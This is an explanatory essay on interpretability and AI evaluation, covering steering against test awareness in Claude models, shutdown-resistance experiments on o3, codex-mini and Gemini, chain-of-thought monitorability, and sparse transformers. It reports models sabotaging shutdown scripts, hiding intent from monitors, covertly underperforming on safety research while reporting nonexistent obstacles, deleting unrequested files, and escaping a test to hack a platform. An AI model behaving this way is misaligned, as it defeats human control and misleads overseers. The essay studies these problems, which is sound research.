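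These checks also don't address the possibility that suppressing test awareness disables a working safeguard. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, which discusses the model of that name, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's suggestion that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how a model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the model would ask it in real use too, and the misbehaviour under steering would overstate the danger to the public, even with a perfectly clean vector. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to test.

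### The method in the 2026 system cards

Suppressing test awareness in Opus 4.6 made the model modestly more cooperative with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, and had limited effects elsewhere. Mowshowitz also reports that steering reduced spoken awareness without much effect on unspoken awareness, so a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still recognise them. The Sonnet 4.5 results have the same problem, since every steering direction reduced remarks about being tested but only some changed the model's behaviour.

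The summary in longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and that Anthropic released the model without fully working out why.

The most detailed measurements are for Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in automated audits. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, it found awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, most of it unspoken. Another 9.4 per cent of turns were ambiguous, and 83 per cent showed no sign of awareness. In 71.3 per cent of conversations, there was no unspoken awareness.

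For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions inside the company. Only seven, roughly 0.3 per cent, showed unspoken awareness. This is some reassurance that the verbaliser doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately, though real sessions with higher stakes might produce more false alarms. The measurements depend on the instrument, as a probe built from contrasting prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The scenarios that provoked the most unspoken awareness showed no obvious difference in alignment scores.

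The steering experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview used three vectors, each averaged over many pairs of prompts, to represent being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, the researchers made vectors from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with human misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the model still did better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The neutral controls again show that the effect depends on the vector's content, but not whether that content is test awareness or something else related to alignment.

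Other experiments on Mythos Preview show that a vector's effect is hard to predict from its name. Researchers used a transcript in which the model had searched a running program's memory for credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Suppressing a unit for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching, although one might expect a model to become more reckless when its representation of risk is suppressed. The model no longer considered searching the memory and did the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the unit also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

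An earlier version of the model did become more reckless when the researchers amplified vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed". It deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. Amplifying vectors for frustration, paranoia, caution, or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

This suggests another explanation for the Sonnet 4.5 results. A vector could raise misbehaviour by making the model think less before it acts, even if the vector carries no information about ethics. In the file-deletion example, the steered model didn't discuss whether it should delete the files, which Anthropic found unusual. The researchers suggest that the steering may have damaged its reasoning somewhat. Comparing how much the model deliberates with and without each vector would help test this explanation.

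Test awareness has remained a problem in newer models. Anthropic reported concerning hints of it in Opus 4.8, and the outside critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company still underestimated it. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. It also reported that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being evaluated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes analyses of internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, to help readers judge how far to trust the behavioural results.

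### A repaired test or a warning about it

Nanda considers the Sonnet 4.5 case a clear example of partial understanding being enough. Anthropic had lost the ability to evaluate its model, and researchers restored it with vectors whose workings they understood very incompletely. Nanda classifies the work as "model internals but not interpretability" because it aimed to control the model, not explain it.

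Partial understanding was enough to conclude that zero misbehaviour on the honeypots gave too favourable a picture, because Anthropic needed only a vector that changed the outcome and random vectors that did not. But to replace the zero with a better estimate of the misbehaviour rate, Anthropic would have to know what the vector removes, which requires more of the understanding that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

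Nanda also says his team would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like test awareness, but he reports that the best method was a vector from one pair of prompts. Such a vector is much easier to make, since anyone with access to the activations can write two sentences in a minute. Whether it also works better is less clear, because the researchers did not match the strengths of the two kinds of vector. In a separate experiment with 50 longer, automated audits, the two directions that most broadly increased concerning behaviour were the SAE unit for fake or suspicious content and the vector from the fictional-versus-real prompts. The researchers also used the SAE to find evidence that this kind of representation had grown during training, which a vector for a concept chosen in advance would have been less likely to reveal.

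Someone who puts behaviour first can take the episode as an argument for better tests, and Anthropic partly agrees. It writes that even a perfect understanding of how a model acts in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how it will act in the real world, and that researchers also need to see it in fully realistic, high-stakes situations. Anthropic declined to publish full results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of blackmail, murder and financial-crime scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a company explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

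But realistic tests are hard to make. Nanda points out that models can detect text written by language models, which rules out most easy ways of producing scenarios, and he can't think of a method he expects to work better than steering here. The two approaches can also support each other. For example, if a verbaliser finds far more test awareness in an artificial scenario than in real work, the scenario's writers know that it needs improving.

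It is still uncertain how much steering added beyond what behavioural methods could achieve, because the only controls for Sonnet 4.5 were unsteered runs and random directions. Researchers could have tested this by rewriting the same honeypots to look more natural, or by telling the model that they were real. Access to the activations would have added little if these methods had produced the same 8 or 9 per cent with similar effort, but a lot if the model had recognised every rewrite as a test.

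### Evidence that other people can check

If the steered model had done something far worse than delete a few invented files, Anthropic would have had to persuade people to act on the result, perhaps by withdrawing a profitable model. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to persuade them.

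Greenblatt imagines a tool, trained on a model's internals, that faithfully reports what the model expects to happen. The tool warns that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people who examine the action and hear it explained still can't see the harm. He doubts that the warning would convince the relevant people to take strong action, even if theory and experiments supported the tool extremely well. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that gives suspicious readings whenever the model gets a fake chance to escape. To convince people, the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many of them can understand, and even solid behavioural evidence might not be enough.

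This argument is about persuasion, so it would apply even to a tool that was always right. It is also a prediction about people, and Greenblatt offers no experiment to support it. One reader of the essay suggested that interpretability researchers treat the argument as a challenge to explain their work better, so that decision-makers understand an alarming probe result.

Greenblatt still sees two main uses for internals, one of which is that they could help researchers find behavioural evidence that would otherwise be hard to find, such as an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. He warns that researchers must visibly avoid searching too hard, because enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned.

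The other use is to detect misalignment when not everyone needs to be convinced. Staff who trust a detector could change how they supervise a model. Researchers could use it to test ways of removing misalignment, and companies could agree in advance how to respond to a given result. A sufficiently robust detector might be used in training, though another reader worried that models would then learn to evade it. In a later addition, Greenblatt also grants that evidence from internals could support one interpretation of a suspicious act over another, as long as the case doesn't rest mainly on that evidence.

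The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is partly an example of the first use. Anyone can see from the transcript that the model deleted the evidence, even without knowing what a steering vector is. But the model did so only after researchers had altered its activations, so a sceptical executive could reply that they had caused the misconduct. Greenblatt's warning about searching too hard is especially relevant here, since the researchers tried 14 directions and adjusted the strengths. The random directions are a good answer to part of this objection, but the executive would have to understand the experiment to see why.

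Whether this counts as leverage depends on what one wants from an intervention that nobody fully understands. Anthropic's researchers learned that their honeypots probably understated the model's misbehaviour, and they called for more realistic tests. The experiment succeeded if it only had to help people inside the company. Someone who thinks the hardest step will be convincing executives, governments or rival developers would want it to help researchers find misconduct by the unaltered model.

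One later decision fits Greenblatt's prediction. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of what models had actually done in cybersecurity evaluation incidents.

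## Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown

Anthropic needed access to activations to suppress test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team also investigated an alarming result, Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown, but it found an answer by reading the model's written reasoning and making a few changes to the prompt.

### Palisade's finding

The result came from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI agents. Its researchers gave models simple maths problems in a computer terminal, where the model ran a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could find the script that carried out the shutdown, and sometimes disabled it.

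Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. According to the first counts in TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs, the coding model codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction.

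Some readers objected that the models had conflicting instructions, since they could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade therefore tried prompts that gave the shutdown priority. Resistance fell, but codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 per cent of runs with one such prompt. This is higher than the original 12 per cent because Palisade had also made other changes to the set-up that increased resistance.

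Palisade also tested for something like a survival drive by warning models that they would never run again after the shutdown. All of them resisted more. The researchers thought the models had probably recognised this scenario as fiction, so they found the result hard to interpret.

### What Gemini wrote before it acted

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect all the problems before it could submit any answers. On its third request, it received a notice that the next request would trigger the shutdown, so obeying meant losing its work.

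The team read the reasoning that Gemini wrote immediately after the warning. In runs where Gemini was told to allow the shutdown but did not, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its main task, or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be a puzzle that was part of the real challenge.

This suggested that Gemini didn't know which instruction mattered more. To test the idea, the team changed the prompt and, separately, the timing of the shutdown, with 1,000 runs of each version:

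| Version of the test by Google DeepMind | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even a harmless look at the files. Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93 per cent of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

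A model that shows no resistance in 1,000 runs may still resist on rare occasions. If it resists with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no resistance is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.003, so the result is compatible with resistance in up to about 3 runs in 1,000. The team acknowledges that more runs, or a modified test, might bring the behaviour back.

### Whether the written reason was the real one

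Palisade's experiments show why a model's stated reasons need checking. OpenAI doesn't show users its models' full chains of thought, so Palisade asked the models to explain themselves afterwards. The models often said they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user, whose instructions ranked below the developer's. When Palisade moved the instruction to the developer's prompt, the models disabled the shutdown script more often, so their explanation was probably a rationalisation.

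Gemini's reasoning passed the same kind of check. It implied that a clear order of priority would change the model's behavior, and stating one in the prompt did change it. This is causal evidence, as it is when researchers alter an activation and the answer changes.

But an instruction can suppress a behaviour without removing its cause. The version with the later shutdown is more informative because it removes the conflict without giving Gemini a stronger order. A model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist shutdown after submitting its answers, and Gemini never resisted. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but considers this test too noisy to measure one.

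One reader of the DeepMind post argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. A model pursuing almost any goal, including finishing a task, has a reason to avoid shutdown, which researchers call instrumental convergence. On this reading, Gemini had reasoned that it should avoid shutdown but gave explicit instructions more weight. Developers can forbid one such behaviour in a prompt, but the reader doubted that they could list them all and expected this kind of reasoning to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

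A member of the team replied that wanting to finish an assigned task is different from having a goal that persists across conversations. If developers can reliably set a model's priorities in plain language, they can tell it to put human control first, which would make the worst outcomes much easier to avoid. The two agreed about what Gemini had done but disagreed about how dangerous a model is that adopts a new goal in every conversation, if each goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

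Another reader thought the original instruction had been clear enough, since someone taking a maths quiz who has agreed to let an examiner take the pen wouldn't normally hide it. The team answered that Gemini's situation was more like an escape room, where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game and the player assumes this is part of the puzzle. If that is how Gemini treated the warning, the experiment provides little evidence about how it would respond to a real shutdown.

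### The Codex models

Nanda reports that Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with DeepMind's clearer prompt. He suspects that coding models seek out anything that looks like a coding puzzle, including a shutdown script. His team couldn't investigate because OpenAI has not released the models' weights.

A commenter on Palisade's post had a similar impression of codex-mini, which seemed to target the script because it was the only interesting programming problem available. The commenter rewrote the prompt to resemble the scoring rules used in training. The model would earn points for finishing the task, but after a shutdown warning it could earn them only if the shutdown happened. With this prompt, codex-mini avoided shutdown in 1 of 100 runs, and o3 and o4-mini never did. The commenter had refined the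 wording by testing it on codex-mini and o4-mini, so the result for o3 is the fairest test.

Palisade Research reported in February 2026 that explicit instructions also reduced shutdown resistance in a model controlling a robot, but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. So clearer instructions usually help a lot, but nobody has shown that one wording works for every model and setting.

### Why interpretability researchers took notice

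The DeepMind team wanted to know whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is misaligned. It tried simple methods first, partly because methods that use internals were expensive to run on a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stopped when the simple methods worked. Nanda writes that the team used to think studying internals was inherently more rigorous, but no longer does. He now thinks rigour comes mainly from trying to disprove one's own explanation and combining several kinds of evidence.

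This leaves interpretability researchers with plenty to do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same period, Nanda imagines a company that catches a model putting a serious security flaw into monitoring code. The model might be misaligned or just confused, and the company is unlikely to respond properly unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. Nanda considers explaining the model's behavior an interpretability problem, even if nobody examines the model's activations.

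Nobody examined the model's internals in this case, so it doesn't show that they would have added nothing. A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested checking whether a direction for avoiding shutdown becomes more active under different prompts. That might help detect the mild preference the team couldn't measure, although the direction could also respond to any text that mentions shutdown.

Palisade Research, whose own evidence was behavioural, has become more interested in internals. Its December 2025 funding appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, argues that behaviour becomes a less reliable sign of a model's motives as it learns more about its situation. Palisade still starts with behavioural experiments because they are easy to scale up, but it also wants to use activations and chains of thought. This is compatible with what Nanda's team found, since a method can work well on Gemini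 2.5 Pro and badly on its successors.

### How long models will reason in readable text

Reading the chain of thought is probably the strongest alternative to studying internals, because it can suggest explanations a tester wouldn't have thought of. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often wrote down their intention to cheat, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack", and that a second language model could flag these thoughts. But when researchers penalised them during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

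In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups published a position paper on monitoring chains of thought. They called the method valuable but warned that it might be fragile. They left open how much models reason in writing because they need to and how much because they tend to, a question Crouse (2025) quotes in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*. Most people need paper to multiply two five-digit numbers, but they can add 2 and 3 while writing about something else. If a model needs to write out a dangerous plan to carry it out, a monitor can read the plan, but if writing it out is only a habit, further training may end it.

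Investigators relied on chains of thought in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt, who worked on the outside investigation, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

A few weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. In one evaluation, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write disproportionately less.

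OpenAI also tested how well models could control their reasoning when instructed to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can control its reasoning may not use that ability to hide anything.

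OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, makes a similar point. The evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which it was instructed to do so, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the idea that models write out the reasoning they cannot do otherwise. But the range of tasks that need little written reasoning may grow as models improve.

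It may also grow because of how companies build models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called an earlier press report about such a technique confused but gave no details. OpenAI has said that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry.

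Newer measurements are consistent with this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most, but thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

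### When the reasoning gives no clue

OpenAI's researchers encountered a similar case with Astra, which was adding unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to OpenAI's account in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag them as misalignment.

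The researchers then gave Astra programming tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. One researcher thought that Astra might find the safety tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly, and said there was no evidence of a strategy.

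So a behavioural method still worked when reading the chain of thought mostly failed. However, the researchers had to notice the poor work and guess that the purpose of the task mattered, whereas the DeepMind team had used hints in Gemini's reasoning to find the right change to the prompt. Without such hints, testers may have to try many more comparisons, and a tool that generates possible explanations from a model's activations becomes more useful.

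How much a probe adds can depend heavily on how many incidents are already caught by reading chains of thought. In an invented example with 100 incidents, a probe catches 60 per cent of those that reading misses. The probe then adds 6 incidents if reading catches 90, and 36 if reading catches only 40.

This is a crux because the value of internals depends on whether models' reasoning stays readable. Researchers who expect models to keep writing out their plans on hard tasks have good reason to invest in better monitors and prompts, while those who expect this to end soon have reason to work on internals now, even if internals rarely beat reading the chain of thought today. The second group must also believe that internal tools will keep working on models whose written reasoning has become uninformative. The 60 per cent in the example might fall too, especially if researchers had used readable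 reasoning to label the probe's training examples. OpenAI is already looking into monitoring activations as one alternative to relying on the chain of thought alone.

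## OpenAI's sparse transformers and the hope of full understanding

OpenAI relies on chains of thought to monitor its models, but a team there has also tried to make a model's internals easier to read. Researchers usually look for circuits by trying to untangle a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with far fewer connections. Leo Gao cites the results as evidence that researchers may one day fully understand neural networks.

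### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from thousands of numbers. A weight of zero is the same as no connection. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced how many weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

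A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a sparse description of a dense model. OpenAI instead made the model itself sparse, so its neurons might be simple enough to study directly.

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron or a single number that some component reads or writes. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the text at hand. An optimiser then sets the switches to minimise

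cost = task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets how much each extra node counts. The team kept the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent. As a check, they also did the reverse, switching off the circuit and leaving everything else on. The model then did very badly at the task.

### How a model closes a string

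In Python, text that opens with a single or double quote has to close with the same kind. For example, a model that has read `print('hello` has to choose a single quote to close the text. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

An early layer computes two numbers at the token that contains the opening quote. One is a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quote. The other gives the type, positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

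At the last token, an attention head collects this information. It multiplies the detector's value at each earlier token by a constant, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the types:

output = share₁ × type₁ + share₂ × type₂ + …

In an example with invented numbers, the opening quote scores 4 and three other tokens score 0, so the opening quote gets a share of 0.95. If its type is −1 and the other tokens have type 0, the output is −0.95, which makes a closing single quote more likely.

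The task uses 9 of the 41 connections between this circuit's four main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. This would matter a great deal for safety, because researchers can't write test prompts for a problem they haven't thought of.

### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

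If each opening bracket counts as 1, a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if a very long row extends the nested list to 40 tokens, still with two opening brackets, the average drops to 0.05 and the circuit classifies the list as flat.

The researchers found that the whole model, not just the pruned circuit, failed on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list twice by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, which suggests that at least some findings from sparse models apply to ordinary ones. A behavioural tester who varied list length would also have found that failure, but perhaps not the comment trick.

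This circuit is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. The researchers doubt anyone could trace the circuit without prompts for the task. They also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

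Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Gao's essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also compares the sparse circuits with a well-known circuit from 2022 for indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads something like "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to" and should continue with "Ann".

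The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the layers between the heads. Gao writes that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older work, which had to explain an existing model. Gao acknowledges this difference but guesses that his team's methods can be extended to existing models.

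Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but can't easily skip zeros scattered through them. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they don't think sparse models can ever be as efficient as dense ones, even on chips designed for sparse models.

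OpenAI's researchers have also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. By comparison, the Gemma model in Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders has 9 billion weights.

To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type of quote. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

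### Whether the model uses the circuit

A circuit that can do a task may not be the one the model uses. Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated the experiment on small models trained on simple stories. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), he reports that sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but that the pruning method could find circuits for behaviour the model didn't have.

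Drori invented a nonsense task in which "when rita went to the woods" should continue with "when", and the same sentence about Leo should continue with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. An optimiser with enough parts to choose from can evidently assemble a circuit that the model never uses as a whole.

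A more worrying result came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name, which is wrong. The two rules differ on "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", where the wrong rule gives "her". The full model got 81 per cent of such sentences right, but many of the 77 pruning runs that met the target on the original examples produced a circuit that followed the wrong rule. Anyone who relied on one of these circuits would have mispredicted the model on sentences where both people had the same gender, which the pruning examples didn't include.

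Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao's team set them to their average values. He thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have needed around 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". He blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. One commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off, so that a circuit couldn't succeed just because a convenient set of nodes was off.

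The bracket circuit correctly predicted failures in the unpruned model, which is better evidence for it than its small size. Other work suggests that sparse models are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, needed a median of 12 neurons to reproduce a prediction. They offer it mainly as a testbed for other tools, because it processes real language but its basic units are known. In one test, SAEs recovered the model's true directions less accurately than transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer does instead of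 just reconstructing its output. Specially built models can therefore be useful to interpretability researchers even if nobody scales them up.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao compares understanding a network to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers inspect a program while it runs. Programmers without one add print statements and learn a little from each run, but with a debugger they may suddenly notice that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when people want to know whether a model is scheming. However, Drori's results show that a pruned circuit may not reflect the model's actual state the way a debugger displays a program's.

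Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future systems, which he expects to look very different from current models. People who fix software by changing settings until it works have no idea when it will break again, because they don't understand why the fix works and so can't judge which changes would endanger it. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

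Some people object that full understanding is too vague to work towards. Gao replies that researchers can measure progress without a perfect definition, as they have done with AI capabilities. For example, they can replace a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. He writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

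This does show that the field still has things to measure. But a score of zero doesn't distinguish a nearly adequate method from a hopeless one, and misleading explanations can score well on weaker measures such as circuit size. Gao adds that researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests, since the resulting papers may look no more impressive than earlier ones. He wants the field to value rigour more.

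### The detail that nobody can hold

The main objection in the comments on Gao's essay is that full understanding is impossible if it means a person can answer any question about a model. The commenter argues that the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human can hold it all in mind.

Even if a person only had to answer one question at a time, looking up the relevant details, being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model could overturn it, which again requires knowing the whole model. Gao's side could settle for answers that are very likely to be right. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but has since seen it run into complications in practice. For instance, when researchers remove one component, others may compensate, so the removed component looks less important than it was. The commenter also wonders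 why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious.

This is a strong objection to promises of certainty, but it doesn't show that deeper explanations are useless. The commenter likes most of the research that Gao defends, wants it in the research portfolio, and thinks much of it is more likely than pragmatic work to apply to future systems that are very different from today's.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

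The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has tried to find out how hard it is to fully understand very small neural networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or weights. The networks ARC has studied most take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

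For a list of two numbers, ARC could write an improved version by hand. It has two hidden neurons, a and b, and sets any negative result to zero. After the first number x, a is x and b is −x. After the second number y, they become

a′ = y − a + b

b′ = a − b − y

The network chooses the first position if a′ is larger and the second if b′ is larger. For the list 5, 3, the first step gives a = 5 and b = 0. The second step gives a′ = −2, which becomes 0, and b′ = 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position. The trained network works in much the same way, but its weights are slightly off, so it gets about one list in 13,000 wrong.

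ARC requires an explanation to provide an estimate of the network's accuracy that is derived from the weights, without running the network on examples. The explanation doesn't have to be easy for a person to understand. In practice, ARC asks whether the estimate is as accurate as one from random testing that uses the same amount of computing.

Full understanding is a stricter standard. ARC measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained, where one bit is a yes-or-no fact that could have gone either way. The total should be no more than the number of bits that training put into the network. For the two-number network, the total is about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausibly low enough. Of these, 22 come from two pairs of numbers that have to be almost equal.

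| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy of the trained network | How well ARC understands it | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully | 100% |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully | 99.99% |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly | 99% |

In the network with 432 parameters, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. One of them keeps track of the largest of the numbers up to the second-to-last. These five neurons have few strong connections. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to any simple role. This fits Gao's bet that sparse connections make networks easier to understand, but it also suggests that the rest of an ordinary network may be much harder to understand.

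ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random testing on most of its larger networks, and has set this as an open challenge for the one with 432 parameters. ARC's standard is much stricter than the one Gao's team used. The string circuit would not count as a full explanation under it, because the circuit has no estimate of this kind. But ARC argues that fully understanding the AlgZoo networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large language model, since large language models can easily do the same tasks.

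ARC ultimately wants an algorithm to produce the explanations, so no person would have to keep all the detail in mind. The algorithm would still have to account for hidden structure, because small errors in the approximations add up. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

### Complex systems and compression

Dan Hendrycks, who prefers to study representations from the top down, thinks reverse engineering starts from a mistaken assumption. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems whose behaviour emerges from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

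They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, but the explanation might have to fit in a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, developers could presumably have built a much simpler model. The explanation will most likely omit the rare cases where no simple rule works, and risks often arise in those cases.

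This is convincing against a short account of a whole model. It is less convincing against explaining one behaviour at a time, since the string circuit is short only because it leaves out everything else the model does. An explanation can also predict rare cases, as the bracket circuit did with long lists. But the researchers needed to know in detail how the circuit counts to make that prediction, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could keep track of such details in a very large model.

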